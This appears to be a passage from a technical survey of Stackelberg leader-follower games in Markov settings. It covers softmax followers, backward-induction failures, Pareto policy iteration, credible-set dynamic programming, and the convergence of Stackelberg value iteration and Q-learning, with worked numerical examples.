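| Two copies on shared trajectories | Strong pull towards a reference policy; known features that fit the follower's values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples | Gradient for one local smoothed response |
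| Constrained follower | Constraints satisfiable with room to spare; leader sets rewards and constraints only | $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples | Gradient of the payoff against the trained follower |

The rates are not comparable across methods because the last column differs from row to row. None of the rates bounds the distance to the leader's best payoff.

### If the real follower is exact

A softmax follower can be a model of behaviour or a computational device. In quantal-response models, which researchers have used for attackers in security games, people choose better options more often but make mistakes, and the temperature is a property of the follower that has to be measured. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, adds an entropy term only to make derivatives exist. The followers in those games may randomise even without it, to hedge against uncertain payoffs.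 Sinha bounds the loss from adding this term, assuming that gradient ascent reaches the global optimum of the smoothed problem.

The difference matters when the leader's assumption is wrong. In the two-by-two game, a leader that expects an exact follower might play $p=0.49$ to stay clear of the tie. The other rows use the best $p$ for the temperature that the leader assumes:

| Leader assumes | Exact follower | Follower with $t=0.1$ | Follower with $t=0.5$ |
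|---|---|---|---|
| Exact follower | 3.49 | 2.59 | 2.51 |
| $t=0.1$ | 3.32 | 3.27 | 2.67 |
| $t=0.5$ | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.77 |

It is safer here for the leader to assume a smoothed follower. A leader that assumes $t=0.1$ loses 0.18 of the possible 3.5 if the follower is exact, whereas a leader that wrongly expects an exact follower loses 0.68.

In other games the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose a job costs the follower 1 and is worth 2 to the leader, and the leader offers a payment for doing it. An exact follower accepts a payment of 1 if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, which leaves the leader 1. Against a softmax follower with $t=1$, the leader's best offer is 0.43, with an expected payoff of 0.57, because the follower sometimes accepts a bad deal. An exact follower refuses that offer, and the leader gets nothing. With $t=0.1$ the leader offers 1.20, which an exact follower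 accepts, leaving the leader 0.80. A leader that uses entropy as a device should therefore test its final policy against an unsmoothed follower.

In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, solving the problem at a fixed temperature generally gave suboptimal solutions to the original problem. Their algorithm lowers the temperature during training, and they prove that it approaches a stationary point of the unsmoothed objective. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ samples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ at a fixed temperature. In the theorem's schedule, the temperature is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of the number of iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes $10^{20}$ times as many iterations.

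As the temperature approaches zero, the follower's response approaches the most random of its best responses, which need not be the one the leader prefers. If the follower in the two-by-two game received zero in every cell, it would play each column half the time at every temperature. The leader would then earn 3 from row 1, compared with 4 under the strong convention and 2 under the weak one.

The proof also assumes that the follower's Hessian is invertible at every policy, with or without smoothing. In the original two-by-two game, this assumption fails at $p=1/2$, where an unsmoothed follower's payoff is flat, so the theorem does not cover the ties that made smoothing necessary.

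## What counts as an optimal leader policy in a Markov game

The gradient methods described so far improve the leader's expected payoff from a given distribution over starting states. With only one decision-maker, that distribution hardly matters, because some stationary policy is best from every state. But in a Markov game, the leader's best policy can depend on where play starts and on how much the leader remembers, so researchers have had to decide what counts as optimal.

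### A game with no stationary optimum

Kudo and Akimoto give an example that they credit to a 2022 seminar talk by Alain Jean-Marie. The game has two states, and the same rules apply in both. The leader can allow the follower to do as it likes or expel it to the other state, and the follower can stay or move. With numbers filled in, the rewards are:

| Leader | Follower | Leader's reward | Follower's reward | Next state |
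|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Stay | 1 | 0 | Same |
| Allow | Move | 0 | 1 | Other |
| Expel | Either | 0 | −2 | Other |

The leader gets a reward only when the follower stays, and the follower gets one only when it moves. If the leader always allows, the follower moves at every step and the leader gets no reward.

The leader can keep the follower in state 1 by playing "allow" in state 1 and "expel" in state 2. If both players have a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, moving out of state 1 would gain the follower 1 now and lose it 2 at the next step, a discounted loss of 1.8, so the follower stays. The leader then earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. If play starts in state 2, the leader must first use a step to expel the follower, and its total is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$. The mirror-image policy, which keeps the follower in state 2, earns 9 from state 1 and 10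 from state 2.

No stationary policy earns 10 from both states. The follower stays in state 1 only if being there is worth at least $1/0.9\approx1.11$ more to it than being in state 2, and it stays in state 2 only if the reverse is true. A threat that keeps the follower in one state therefore can't also keep it in the other.

Threats of this kind work only if the follower cares about the future and can affect the next state. Víctor Bucarey and colleagues showed that a stationary optimum exists if the follower is myopic, or if its actions have no effect on the next state. In the example, a myopic follower would always move, and the leader would earn zero under every policy.

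Policy-gradient methods avoid the conflict by averaging over starting states. If play starts in state 1 with probability $w$, holding the follower there earns $9+w$ on average and the mirror-image policy earns $10-w$, so the leader should hold the follower in state 1 if $w>1/2$. The optimal policy therefore depends on $w$, whereas for a single agent, maximizing the average gives a policy that is optimal from every state, as long as every state has some probability of being the start. A leader that chose its policy for state 1 but finds itself in state 2 would prefer to switch.

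The optimum defined by averaging can still be hard to find. Suppose the leader starts by allowing with probability 1/2 in both states. The follower always moves, and would still do so if the leader changed its policy slightly. The leader's payoff is zero for all these policies, so the partial gradient and the total derivative are both zero whatever the weights.

### What memory adds

A leader that remembers where play began can earn 10 from either starting state by keeping the follower in that state.

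Memory can also help when the starting state is fixed. Suppose the follower first chooses between working, which gives it −1 and the leader 3, and resting, which gives both players 0. The two choices lead to different states, but both states lead to the same final state, where the leader can transfer 2 of its own payoff to the follower as a bonus. A stationary leader must use the same policy in the final state whether the follower worked or rested. The follower therefore rests, and the leader's best payoff is 0. A leader that remembers the path can promise the bonus only for work. The follower then works, and each player gets 1, ignoring discounting.

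*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* cites a 2012 paper by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Satinder Singh for the point that a leader may need more than the current state to play optimally. The follower must then also track the leader's memory, because the right response in a given state can depend on the history.

### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction solves a game from the end, choosing the best action at each state given what will happen afterwards. Value iteration for a single agent relies on the same principle. The paper shows how it fails for a leader in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue:

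| State | Who moves | Leader's payoff if the mover takes | Follower's payoff if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leader | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Follower | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Leader | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Follower | 2 | 4 |

The follower takes in state 4. Knowing this, the leader prefers a payoff of 3 to 2 and takes in state 3. The follower then prefers a payoff of 2 to 1 and takes in state 2, so the leader takes in state 1. The payoffs are (1, 0).

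If the leader instead commits to continuing in both of its states, the follower can expect 4 by continuing in state 2 and only 2 by taking, so it continues and the payoffs are (2, 4). Continuing in state 3 gives the leader 1 less than taking would, but without that commitment the follower would take in state 2. Backward induction accounts for the leader's loss in state 3 but not for its gain from the follower's decision in state 2.

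A leader that takes in states 1 and 3 can't gain by changing its choice in one state at a time. It gains only by switching to continue in both. Continuing only in state 3 lowers its payoff from that state. If it continues only in state 1, the follower takes in state 2 and the leader gets nothing.

Continuing in both states is a stationary policy, so the leader doesn't need memory to follow it. The leader can do even better by randomising. If it takes in state 3 with probability 2/3, the follower expects $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times4=2$ from continuing in state 2, the same as from taking. If the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets $\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times2\approx2.67$.

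### Improving the leader's payoff in every state

Because a stationary optimum may not exist, Kudo and Akimoto use a weaker target, Pareto optimality, which treats the leader's values from different states as separate objectives. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives the leader at least as high a value from every state and a higher value from at least one. In the two-state game, both ways of holding the follower are Pareto-optimal. When a stationary optimum exists, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the optimal ones.

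Their algorithm extends policy iteration, a single-agent method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Let $\pi$ be the leader's current policy, $\tilde\pi$ a candidate to replace it, and $\tilde\mu$ the follower's best response to the whole of $\tilde\pi$. Write $V_L^\pi$ for the leader's value when the follower best-responds to $\pi$, and define

$$Q_L^{\pi}(s,\tilde\pi)=r_L(s,\tilde\pi,\tilde\mu)+\gamma_L\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\tilde\pi,\tilde\mu)\,V_L^{\pi}(s').$$

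This is the leader's payoff from one step of the candidate, with the follower already responding to it in full, followed by the old policy's value. The policy improvement theorem states that

$$Q_L^{\pi}(s,\tilde\pi)\ge V_L^{\pi}(s)\ \text{for every }s\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_L^{\tilde\pi}(s)\ge V_L^{\pi}(s)\ \text{for every }s.$$

The proof applies the one-step comparison repeatedly. If following the candidate policy for one step before returning to the old policy never lowers the leader's value, then following it for two steps doesn't either, and so on until the candidate has replaced the old policy entirely.

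Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's value in every state against the follower's best response.
2. Find the candidates that pass the test in every state.
3. Switch to the candidate with the highest weighted sum of $Q_L^\pi$ over states, or stop if no candidate improves on the current values.

The leader has to compare whole policies instead of choosing the best action in each state separately, as a single agent can, because a change in one state can alter the follower's response in another. Comparing whole policies lets the algorithm escape the flat region of the two-state game. Starting from a value of zero in both states, the policy that holds the follower in state 1 has $Q$-values of 1 and 0, so it passes the algorithm's test. The leader's values rise to 10 and 9 in one iteration. With more weight on state 2, the algorithm would choose the other policy.

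Kudo and Akimoto prove that the leader's value never falls in any state and that the values converge. If the leader is myopic, the limit is on the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal values. For other leaders, they prove only that if another policy is better in every state, its smallest improvement is at most $\gamma_L$ times its largest. With $\gamma_L=0.9$, the algorithm could stop even though some policy would add 9 to the leader's value in one state and 10 in another.

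The algorithm can miss such a policy because a candidate passes the test only if its gain in each state is at least $\gamma_L$ times its expected gain in the next state. With $\gamma_L=0.9$, a candidate that gains 1 in the current state and 2 in the next one fails, because 1 is less than $0.9\times2=1.8$.

Even a Pareto-optimal policy may be a poor choice for a leader that knows where play starts. In the centipede game, taking in both states gives the leader 1 when play starts in state 1 and 3 when it starts in state 3. Continuing in both gives it 2 from either state. No policy dominates taking in both states, so this policy, which is the outcome of backward induction, is Pareto-optimal. The algorithm would never leave it, because it accepts no loss of value in state 3, even if play always begins in state 1. If the algorithm starts from continuing in both states, it can reach 2.67, so the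 result depends heavily on the initial policy.

Searching over whole policies also takes a lot of computation. Kudo and Akimoto suggest dividing the leader's policies into regions where the follower's response stays the same, and using gradients within each region. The number of regions could grow exponentially with the number of states, although they argue that few follower policies are best responses. The method requires the transition probabilities and the follower's response to any policy, and they report no experiments.

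### Planning over credible sets

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* studies strong Stackelberg equilibria in games with a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps. The leader can use memory. Each player sees the current state and its own past actions, but not the other's actions.

The method delays the follower's choice until the leader's policy is complete, because the follower's best response depends on the whole policy. While building the policy step by step, the planner records an occupancy state for each way the follower could have behaved so far. An occupancy state gives the probability of every combination of current state and player histories. Together, these occupancy states form a credible set.

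When the leader adds a rule for the next step, one credible set turns into another with no randomness. At the end, the planner finds the occupancy states with the highest total reward for the follower and, among those, takes the highest total for the leader:

$$R(c)=\max\Big\{\rho_L(o)\;:\;o\in\arg\max_{o'\in c}\rho_F(o')\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the final credible set, and $\rho_L(o)$ and $\rho_F(o)$ are the players' expected total rewards under occupancy state $o$. In the centipede game, leaving out endings in which the follower continues in state 4, the calculation is:

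| Leader's policy | Possible totals (leader, follower) | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take in state 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Continue, then take in state 3 | (0, 2), (3, 1) | 0 |
| Continue in both | (0, 2), (2, 4) | 2 |
| Continue, then take with probability 2/3 | (0, 2), (2.67, 2) | 2.67 |

A Bellman equation now holds again, with credible sets in place of states. If $T(c,\delta)$ is the set that results when the leader adds rule $\delta$, then

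$$v_t(c)=\max_\delta v_{t+1}\big(T(c,\delta)\big).$$

The paper proves that the reduction preserves the value of every leader policy, and that optimal policies in the new problem correspond to strong Stackelberg equilibria of the original game.

The drawback is that the sets can be large. With two states and two actions, a follower can face 21 histories in three steps, which allows more than two million deterministic policies. The planner can discard an occupancy state if another has the same probabilities for the current state and has given both players at least as much reward so far, and one of them more. The proof that this pruning is harmless at every step covers only leaders without memory. A leader with memory may later treat the histories behind the two occupancy states differently.

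For larger problems, the paper's algorithm samples credible sets and finds the leader's rule at each by mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. Its error bound is proportional to the distance between the sampled sets and the rest. The paper justifies this approximation by arguing that similar credible sets have similar values, but that is not true in general. If the two columns of the two-by-two game from the first section lead to different final states, pruning removes neither. The credible sets for $p=0.499$ and $p=0.501$ are then only 0.004 apart by the paper's measure, but the leader gets 3.499 from one and 1.501 from the other.

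The proof wrongly assumes that a small change in the follower's payoffs changes its set of best behaviours only slightly. When behaviours tie for best, a tiny change in payoffs can remove one from the set. The error bound is therefore doubtful for leaders that randomise, but the lossless reduction does not depend on it.

### How hard the problem is

In a one-shot game, a leader can find its best mixed commitment in polynomial time by solving one linear programme for each follower action. Finding an optimal commitment is harder in Markov games, and Joshua Letchford and colleagues studied the complexity of this problem in 2012. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a leader with a deterministic, memoryless policy can reach a given payoff, so no polynomial-time algorithm for that decision is known.

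The proof starts from the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. In the corresponding game, the leader moves around the network. It earns 1 each time it leaves the starting point, and the follower pays a cost of 1 at the same moments. With a discount factor of 1/2, a loop of $n$ points has a total of

$$1+2^{-n}+2^{-2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-2^{-n}}.$$

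On a network of four points, a full tour has a value of 16/15, and a loop of three points has a higher value, 8/7. The follower decides whether to take part before the leader moves, and takes part only if its total cost is at most 16/15. If the leader needs a payoff of at least 16/15, its total must be exactly 16/15, so it has to find the full tour.

This argument relies on the ban on randomising. A leader that may randomise could solve these particular games by linear programming, because it only has to maximise its reward while keeping the follower's cost within a limit. The theorem does not show how hard the general problem is for such a leader.

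### What the experiments found

The paper compares its algorithm, with and without memory for the leader, against backward induction and a version that assumes a myopic follower. The leader's payoffs in games of six steps were:

| Game | With memory | Without memory | Backward induction | Myopic follower assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
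| Dec-Tiger | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Broadcast channel | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Patrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods' results differ only in the first two of the five games, centipede and Match. Memory adds nothing in the centipede game, so the difference there shows the value of commitment. Match, which comes from Vorobeychik and Singh, is the only game in which memory raised the leader's payoff. In the other three, the players' interests either coincide or conflict outright, and the simpler methods do just as well.

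Policies with memory can also take much longer to compute. In the broadcast-channel game, the version with memory took 208.6 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for the version without it, and both achieved the same payoff. Two older exact methods exceeded the ten-minute limit per run in every game of three or more steps.

The experiments use a short horizon of six steps. By the paper's formula, approximating an endless game to within 0.01 takes 66 steps when rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The experiments therefore support the method on small games but don't show that it can handle long ones.

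### An existence theorem for a different equilibrium

He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, prove that a stationary Stackelberg equilibrium exists and is unique under certain conditions. This may seem to remove the difficulty in the two-state game, but they define the equilibrium differently. Their conditions on the two policies, in the notation used here, are

$$\mu^*\in\arg\max_\mu V_F^{\pi^*,\mu}(s),\qquad\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi V_L^{\pi,\mu^*}(s)\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

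The leader's condition holds the follower's policy fixed at $\mu^*$. A leader that anticipated the follower's reaction would evaluate each of its own policies against the follower's best response to that policy. He et al. describe the leader as anticipating its influence, but their definition only requires each player to respond optimally to the other, so it describes a Nash equilibrium.

The proof assumes that each player has a unique best response. The leader's best response changes by at most $d_L$ times any change in the follower's policy, and the follower's changes by at most $d_F$ times any change in the leader's. If $d_Ld_F<1$, each round of alternating best responses brings any two starting policies closer together, so the process has exactly one fixed point.

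The theorem is for finite games, but the same argument works in the quantity-setting market. Each firm's best response to an output of $q$ is $(12-q)/2$, so $d_L=d_F=1/2$ and their product is 1/4. A leader that starts at its Stackelberg output of 6 and repeatedly responds to the follower's latest output produces 4.5, then 4.125, then about 4.03. Its output approaches the Nash output of 4, just as it would if the leader followed its partial gradient.

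In the two-state game, both ways of holding the follower satisfy the definition. If the follower always leaves state 2, a leader that takes this as given cannot do better than to wait for it in state 1. The leader does not take into account that a different policy could have held the follower in state 2. The definition therefore allows an equilibrium in a game with no stationary optimum. It also allows more than one, because the theorem's conditions do not hold in this game.

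The paper formally defines the follower's policy as a function of the state alone. If that policy also took the leader's current action as an input, a leader that holds it fixed could still anticipate some of the follower's reactions.

The conditions are also hard to meet. He and colleagues show that an entropy bonus, which rewards randomising, makes the best responses smooth enough to bound $d_L$ and $d_F$. Suppose that actions don't affect the next state and that changing one action changes a reward by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of temperature $t$, their bound on each constant is $10/t$, so it guarantees convergence only if $t$ exceeds 10. At that temperature, a player choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one only about 52% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover lower temperatures, though the process may well converge there too.

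He and colleagues extend the theorem to a very large population of followers, where the leader again takes the population's behaviour as given. Zeng and colleagues study a similar population model, but they write the followers' equilibrium as a function of the leader's policy and evaluate the leader's reward at that equilibrium. Their leader therefore anticipates the followers' reaction, so the two papers have different targets, although both call them Stackelberg solutions.

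## Stackelberg value iteration and Q-learning

Most value-based methods for Stackelberg games work on one state at a time. They treat the current Q-values in a state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, solve that game for the leader, and pass both players' payoffs back to earlier states. This takes far less computation than searching over whole policies, but it relies on the same state-by-state reasoning that fails in the centipede game. The Q-values may converge to values that give the leader a poor policy, or they may not converge.

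### The one-step operator

Let $v_L(s')$ and $v_F(s')$ be the current guesses of what each state is worth to the leader and the follower. Each pair of actions in state $s$ is then worth

$$Q_i(s,a,b)=r_i(s,a,b)+\gamma_i\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v_i(s'),\qquad i\in\{L,F\}.$$

For a fixed $s$, these numbers fill two payoff tables like those of the two-by-two game. Let $x_s$ be the leader's best mixed commitment in that game and $b_s$ the follower's response, with the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour. The one-step operator $T$ replaces the old guesses with the payoffs at this solution:

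$$(Tv)_i(s)=\sum_a x_s(a)\,Q_i(s,a,b_s).$$

Stackelberg value iteration applies $T$ to every state, again and again. A fixed point is a pair of value functions that $T$ leaves unchanged.

Suppose the two-by-two game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9. There is only one state, so the discounted future value adds the same amount to every cell of a player's table, and the game's solution never changes. Starting from zero, the leader's value rises to 3.5, then 6.65, then 9.49, and approaches 35. The follower's value approaches 5.

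### One linear programme per follower action

To solve the small game, the leader can ask, for each follower action $b$, how much it could earn if it had to make $b$ a best response. This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints are all linear in the leader's probabilities:

$$\max_x\sum_a x_a\,Q_L(a,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x_a\,Q_F(a,b)\ge\sum_a x_a\,Q_F(a,b')\ \text{ for every }b'.$$

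The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the best result over all follower actions is an optimal commitment.

In the two-by-two game, column 1 is a best response when $p\ge1/2$. The leader then earns $1+p$, so the first programme has a maximum of 2, at $p=1$. Column 2 is a best response when $p\le1/2$. The leader then earns $3+p$, so the second programme has a maximum of 3.5, at $p=1/2$. The leader therefore chooses $p=1/2$ and earns 3.5. If no commitment makes a particular follower action a best response, the programme for that action has no solution and the leader ignores it.

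Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged these programmes into one. The merged programme's variables are the probabilities $z_{ab}$ of each cell of the table, and its constraints ensure that a follower told to play $b$ cannot gain by playing anything else. A correlated equilibrium must satisfy the same constraints and similar ones for the leader. Dropping the leader's constraints cannot lower the leader's best payoff, which gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that commitment gives the leader at least as much as any correlated equilibrium. The merged programme gives the leader no more than the best of the separate ones, since its value is a weighted average of payoffs they allow. In the two-by-two game it also gives 3.5.

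If the follower sees the leader's action and not just its strategy, the leader doesn't need a linear programme. It finds the follower's best column for each row, then picks the row that gives the leader the highest payoff. In the two-by-two game, the leader's payoffs from the two rows are then 2 and 3, so the operator backs up 3 instead of 3.5.

### Learning the values from play

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Ville Könönen's asymmetric Q-learning, from 2004, does without them. After the players take actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, receive $r_L$ and $r_F$ and arrive in $s'$, each player's table changes by

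$$Q_i(s,a,b)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a,b)+\eta\big[r_i+\gamma_i\,\mathrm{val}_i(s')-Q_i(s,a,b)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{val}_i(s')$ is player $i$'s payoff in the Stackelberg solution of the small game at $s'$. This is ordinary Q-learning with a Stackelberg solution in place of the maximum. The formula works whether the follower sees the leader's strategy or its action, since only the small game differs. As *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the leader must have access to the follower's rewards and keep a copy of the follower's value function. Without that copy it could not work out how the follower will respond.

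Tables become impractical when there are many states or the follower's actions are continuous. *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (2019), by Haifeng Zhang and colleagues, replaces them with neural networks. The leader learns a Q-network, and the follower learns an actor $\mu(s,a)$ that takes the leader's action as an input. The leader computes $Q_L(s,a,\mu(s,a))$ for each $a$ and picks the action with the highest value. The method therefore assumes that the follower knows the leader's action, and it restricts the leader to deterministic policies.

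The two agents train together but act separately. Each has a copy of the leader's critic and the follower's actor, so the follower can compute the leader's action instead of waiting to see it. This suits a team of robots built by one company, but not a leader whose follower is a customer or an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues studied coordination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so there are two Nash equilibria. Learners that solve for a Nash equilibrium in every state must share a rule for choosing between the two. If one driver leads by moving first, that move determines which equilibrium they reach.

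### Why small changes can grow

Single-agent value iteration converges because taking a maximum never amplifies errors. If no entry of a Q-table changes by more than $\delta$, its largest entry changes by at most $\delta$, and discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma\delta$. An operator that shrinks every difference by a fixed factor is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start.

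The Stackelberg operator lacks this property because the leader's value depends on the follower's choice, which a small change in the follower's values can switch. Take a state in which the leader's action makes no difference. The follower's first action is worth 1.00 to the follower and 0 to the leader, and its second is worth 0.99 to the follower and 10 to the leader. The follower chooses the first, so the leader gets 0. If the follower's value for the second action rises by 0.02, the follower switches and the leader's value jumps to 10. The leader's value changes by 500 times as much as the follower's, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces this only to 450 times.

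A leader that can influence the follower by randomising is less sensitive to errors in the follower's payoffs. Adding 0.02 to the follower's payoffs in column 1 of the two-by-two game moves the tie from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.49$, and the leader's value falls from 3.5 to 3.49. But even a smooth response can amplify errors. If the leader's payoffs were a thousand times larger, the same 0.02 change would lower its value by 10.

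In a zero-sum game this cannot happen, because two actions that are worth nearly the same to the follower are also worth nearly the same to the leader. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, proved the general inequality. For any two payoff functions $f$ and $h$,

$$\Big|\max_x\min_y f(x,y)-\max_x\min_y h(x,y)\Big|\le\max_{x,y}|f(x,y)-h(x,y)|.$$

The operator is therefore a contraction with factor $\gamma$, even if the leader's action restricts what the follower may do. Value iteration from zero comes within $\varepsilon$ of the unique solution after

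$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

rounds, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 70 rounds. A single round may still be expensive, since with continuous actions the small game can itself be NP-hard.

Nash-based methods have a similar problem in general-sum games. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000) gives an example in which discounted value iteration with Nash solutions never converges, and proves that the method finds a Nash equilibrium if the game has a fixed number of steps. Stackelberg value iteration also terminates in that case, but it finds the backward-induction outcome, which may not be the leader's best. In the centipede game, this outcome gives the leader 1 when it could have had 2.67.

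### When the fixed point is the right answer

The follower's response in the small game can flip between rounds only because its continuation values change. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) shows that the response is independent of these values only under the two conditions that the previous section gave for a stationary optimum. Either the follower is myopic and gives its continuation values no weight, or its action does not affect the next state, so its continuation value is the same for every action. The second condition holds in a patrol game if only the guard's movements change the state and the intruder just picks a target.

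In both cases the follower's set of best responses to each leader strategy stays the same from round to round. The leader is then maximising over a fixed set of options, as a single agent does, and its operator is a contraction with factor $\gamma_L$. After $n$ rounds from zero, its value is within

$$\frac{2\gamma_L^{\,n}R}{1-\gamma_L}$$

of the fixed point. With $R=1$ and $\gamma_L=0.9$, 73 rounds bring the error below 0.01. Bucarey and colleagues proved that this fixed point is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium from every starting state, and that policy iteration reaches it too. Making the leader myopic instead does not help, since they give a game with a myopic leader and no stationary equilibrium.

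The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since value iteration also converged to the equilibrium in a two-state game that meets neither. The later version of *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* adds that the fixed point and the equilibrium coincide in team games, where both players have the same objective. When the follower switches actions in such a game, the switch benefits both players.

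### A landlord who cannot threaten

Outside these cases value iteration can go wrong in several ways, and a simplified version of one of Bucarey and colleagues' examples shows two of them. A landlord, the leader, wants a tenant to leave. Once the tenant has gone, the landlord earns 2 at every step and the tenant earns nothing. Until then the rewards are:

| Landlord | Tenant | Landlord's reward | Tenant's reward | Afterwards |
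|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Stay | 0 | 1 | Tenant remains |
| Wait | Leave | 1 | 1 | Tenant gone |
| Evict | Stay | −1 | −2 | Tenant gone |
| Evict | Leave | −2 | −2 | Tenant gone |

The tenant's discount factor is 1/2. The landlord's best stationary policy is to evict with probability 1/3 at every step. The tenant then expects $\tfrac13(-2)+\tfrac23(1)=0$ from each step it remains, so it gains nothing by staying. It breaks the tie in the landlord's favour and leaves at once.

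If the landlord's discount factor is 1/4, this policy is worth 0.67 to the landlord. The operator's only fixed point is worth 0 to the landlord, who always waits while the tenant stays forever and gets a value of 2. In the small game, the tenant compares leaving with staying and receiving a future value of 2. The operator holds that future value fixed while it solves the small game, so threatening eviction with probability 1/3 does not change it. The tenant therefore stays, and the threat seems useless to the landlord.

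If the landlord's discount factor is 1/2, there is no fixed point. The future without the tenant is now worth 4 to the landlord. Starting from zero, value iteration soon repeats these three rounds:

| Values going in (landlord, tenant) | Solution of the small game | Values coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −2 | Wait, leave | 3, 1 |
| 3, 1 | Wait, stay | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | Evict, stay | 1, −2 |

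When the tenant expects eviction later, it leaves now, so the landlord thinks it can wait. Once the landlord waits, the tenant prefers to stay, and after another round the landlord prefers to evict. The best stationary policy is worth 2, and none of the policies in the cycle achieves that value. A landlord that stopped after the first row would expect 3 from waiting but get 0, because the tenant never leaves if it never faces eviction.

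In a third example from Bucarey and colleagues, a fixed point exists and is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but value iteration started from zero never reaches it.

They also tried solving for the whole policy at once, using a nonlinear programme proposed by Vorobeychik and Singh. On the full version of the landlord's game, this found the equilibrium at every tested discount factor for which one exists, while policy iteration found it at none of them. However, such programmes are hard to solve for large games, and when no stationary equilibrium exists, the solution depends on the weight given to each starting state.

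### What the fixed point means

Kudo and Akimoto proved what a fixed point represents in general. Let $V_L$ and $V_F$ be its value functions and $\bar\pi$ the leader's policy there. For any other leader policy $\pi$, let $\rho(\pi)$ be the response of a follower that believes its continuation values will remain $V_F$ whatever the leader does. Then, in every state,

$$V_L(s)=\max_\pi V_L^{\pi,\rho(\pi)}(s),\qquad V_F(s)=\max_\mu V_F^{\bar\pi,\mu}(s).$$

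In the second equation, the actual follower plays a best response to $\bar\pi$. In the first, the leader's policy is optimal only against the imagined follower $\rho$, which reacts to what the leader does now but ignores what the same policy implies for later. The leader's optimization therefore accounts for the immediate effect of a commitment but not for its effect on the follower's expectations.

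A fixed point of the operator lies between the two solution concepts of the previous section. A leader in the equilibrium of He and colleagues takes the follower's whole policy as given, while a Stackelberg leader anticipates the response to its own whole policy. At a fixed point, the leader anticipates the response only within a single step. In the two-by-two game, which has one state, this is enough to obtain the full 3.5. In the landlord's game, the landlord gains nothing from it, because the landlord's power comes entirely from what the tenant expects to happen later.

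Kudo and Akimoto also showed that bi-level actor-critic aims at the same kind of fixed point, with the leader restricted to deterministic policies. Better networks or more data would not help, because even perfect training leads to the wrong target. Kudo and Akimoto's Pareto-optimal policy iteration avoids this problem by computing the follower's response to each candidate policy as a whole. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* avoids it by recording every way the follower might have behaved, instead of summarising the follower's future in one number per state.

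### Testing a finite-time bound

Jeong and Lee offer what they describe as the first finite-time guarantee for Q-value iteration in general-sum Stackelberg Markov games. In their version the follower sees the leader's action, both players use deterministic policies, and rewards and initial Q-values lie between −1 and 1. If $Q^*_L$ is the leader's Q-function at a solution, they prove that after $k$ rounds

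$$\max_{s,a,b}\big|Q_{L,k}(s,a,b)-Q^*_L(s,a,b)\big|\le\frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}+\frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term goes to zero over time. The second remains no matter how much computation is used, so the strength of the guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, which comes from an assumption about both players. For the leader, the assumption is that, at the action the leader chooses, no other follower action would leave the leader more than $\varepsilon$ worse off. This must hold in every state and every round.

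Jeong and Lee show that a suitable $\varepsilon$ always exists, but their argument only guarantees $\varepsilon=2/(1-\gamma)$, the full width of the range in which Q-values can lie. The floor is then $6/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is larger than any error the algorithm could make:

| Discount factor | Largest possible error | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 600 |
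| 0.99 | 200 | 60,000 |

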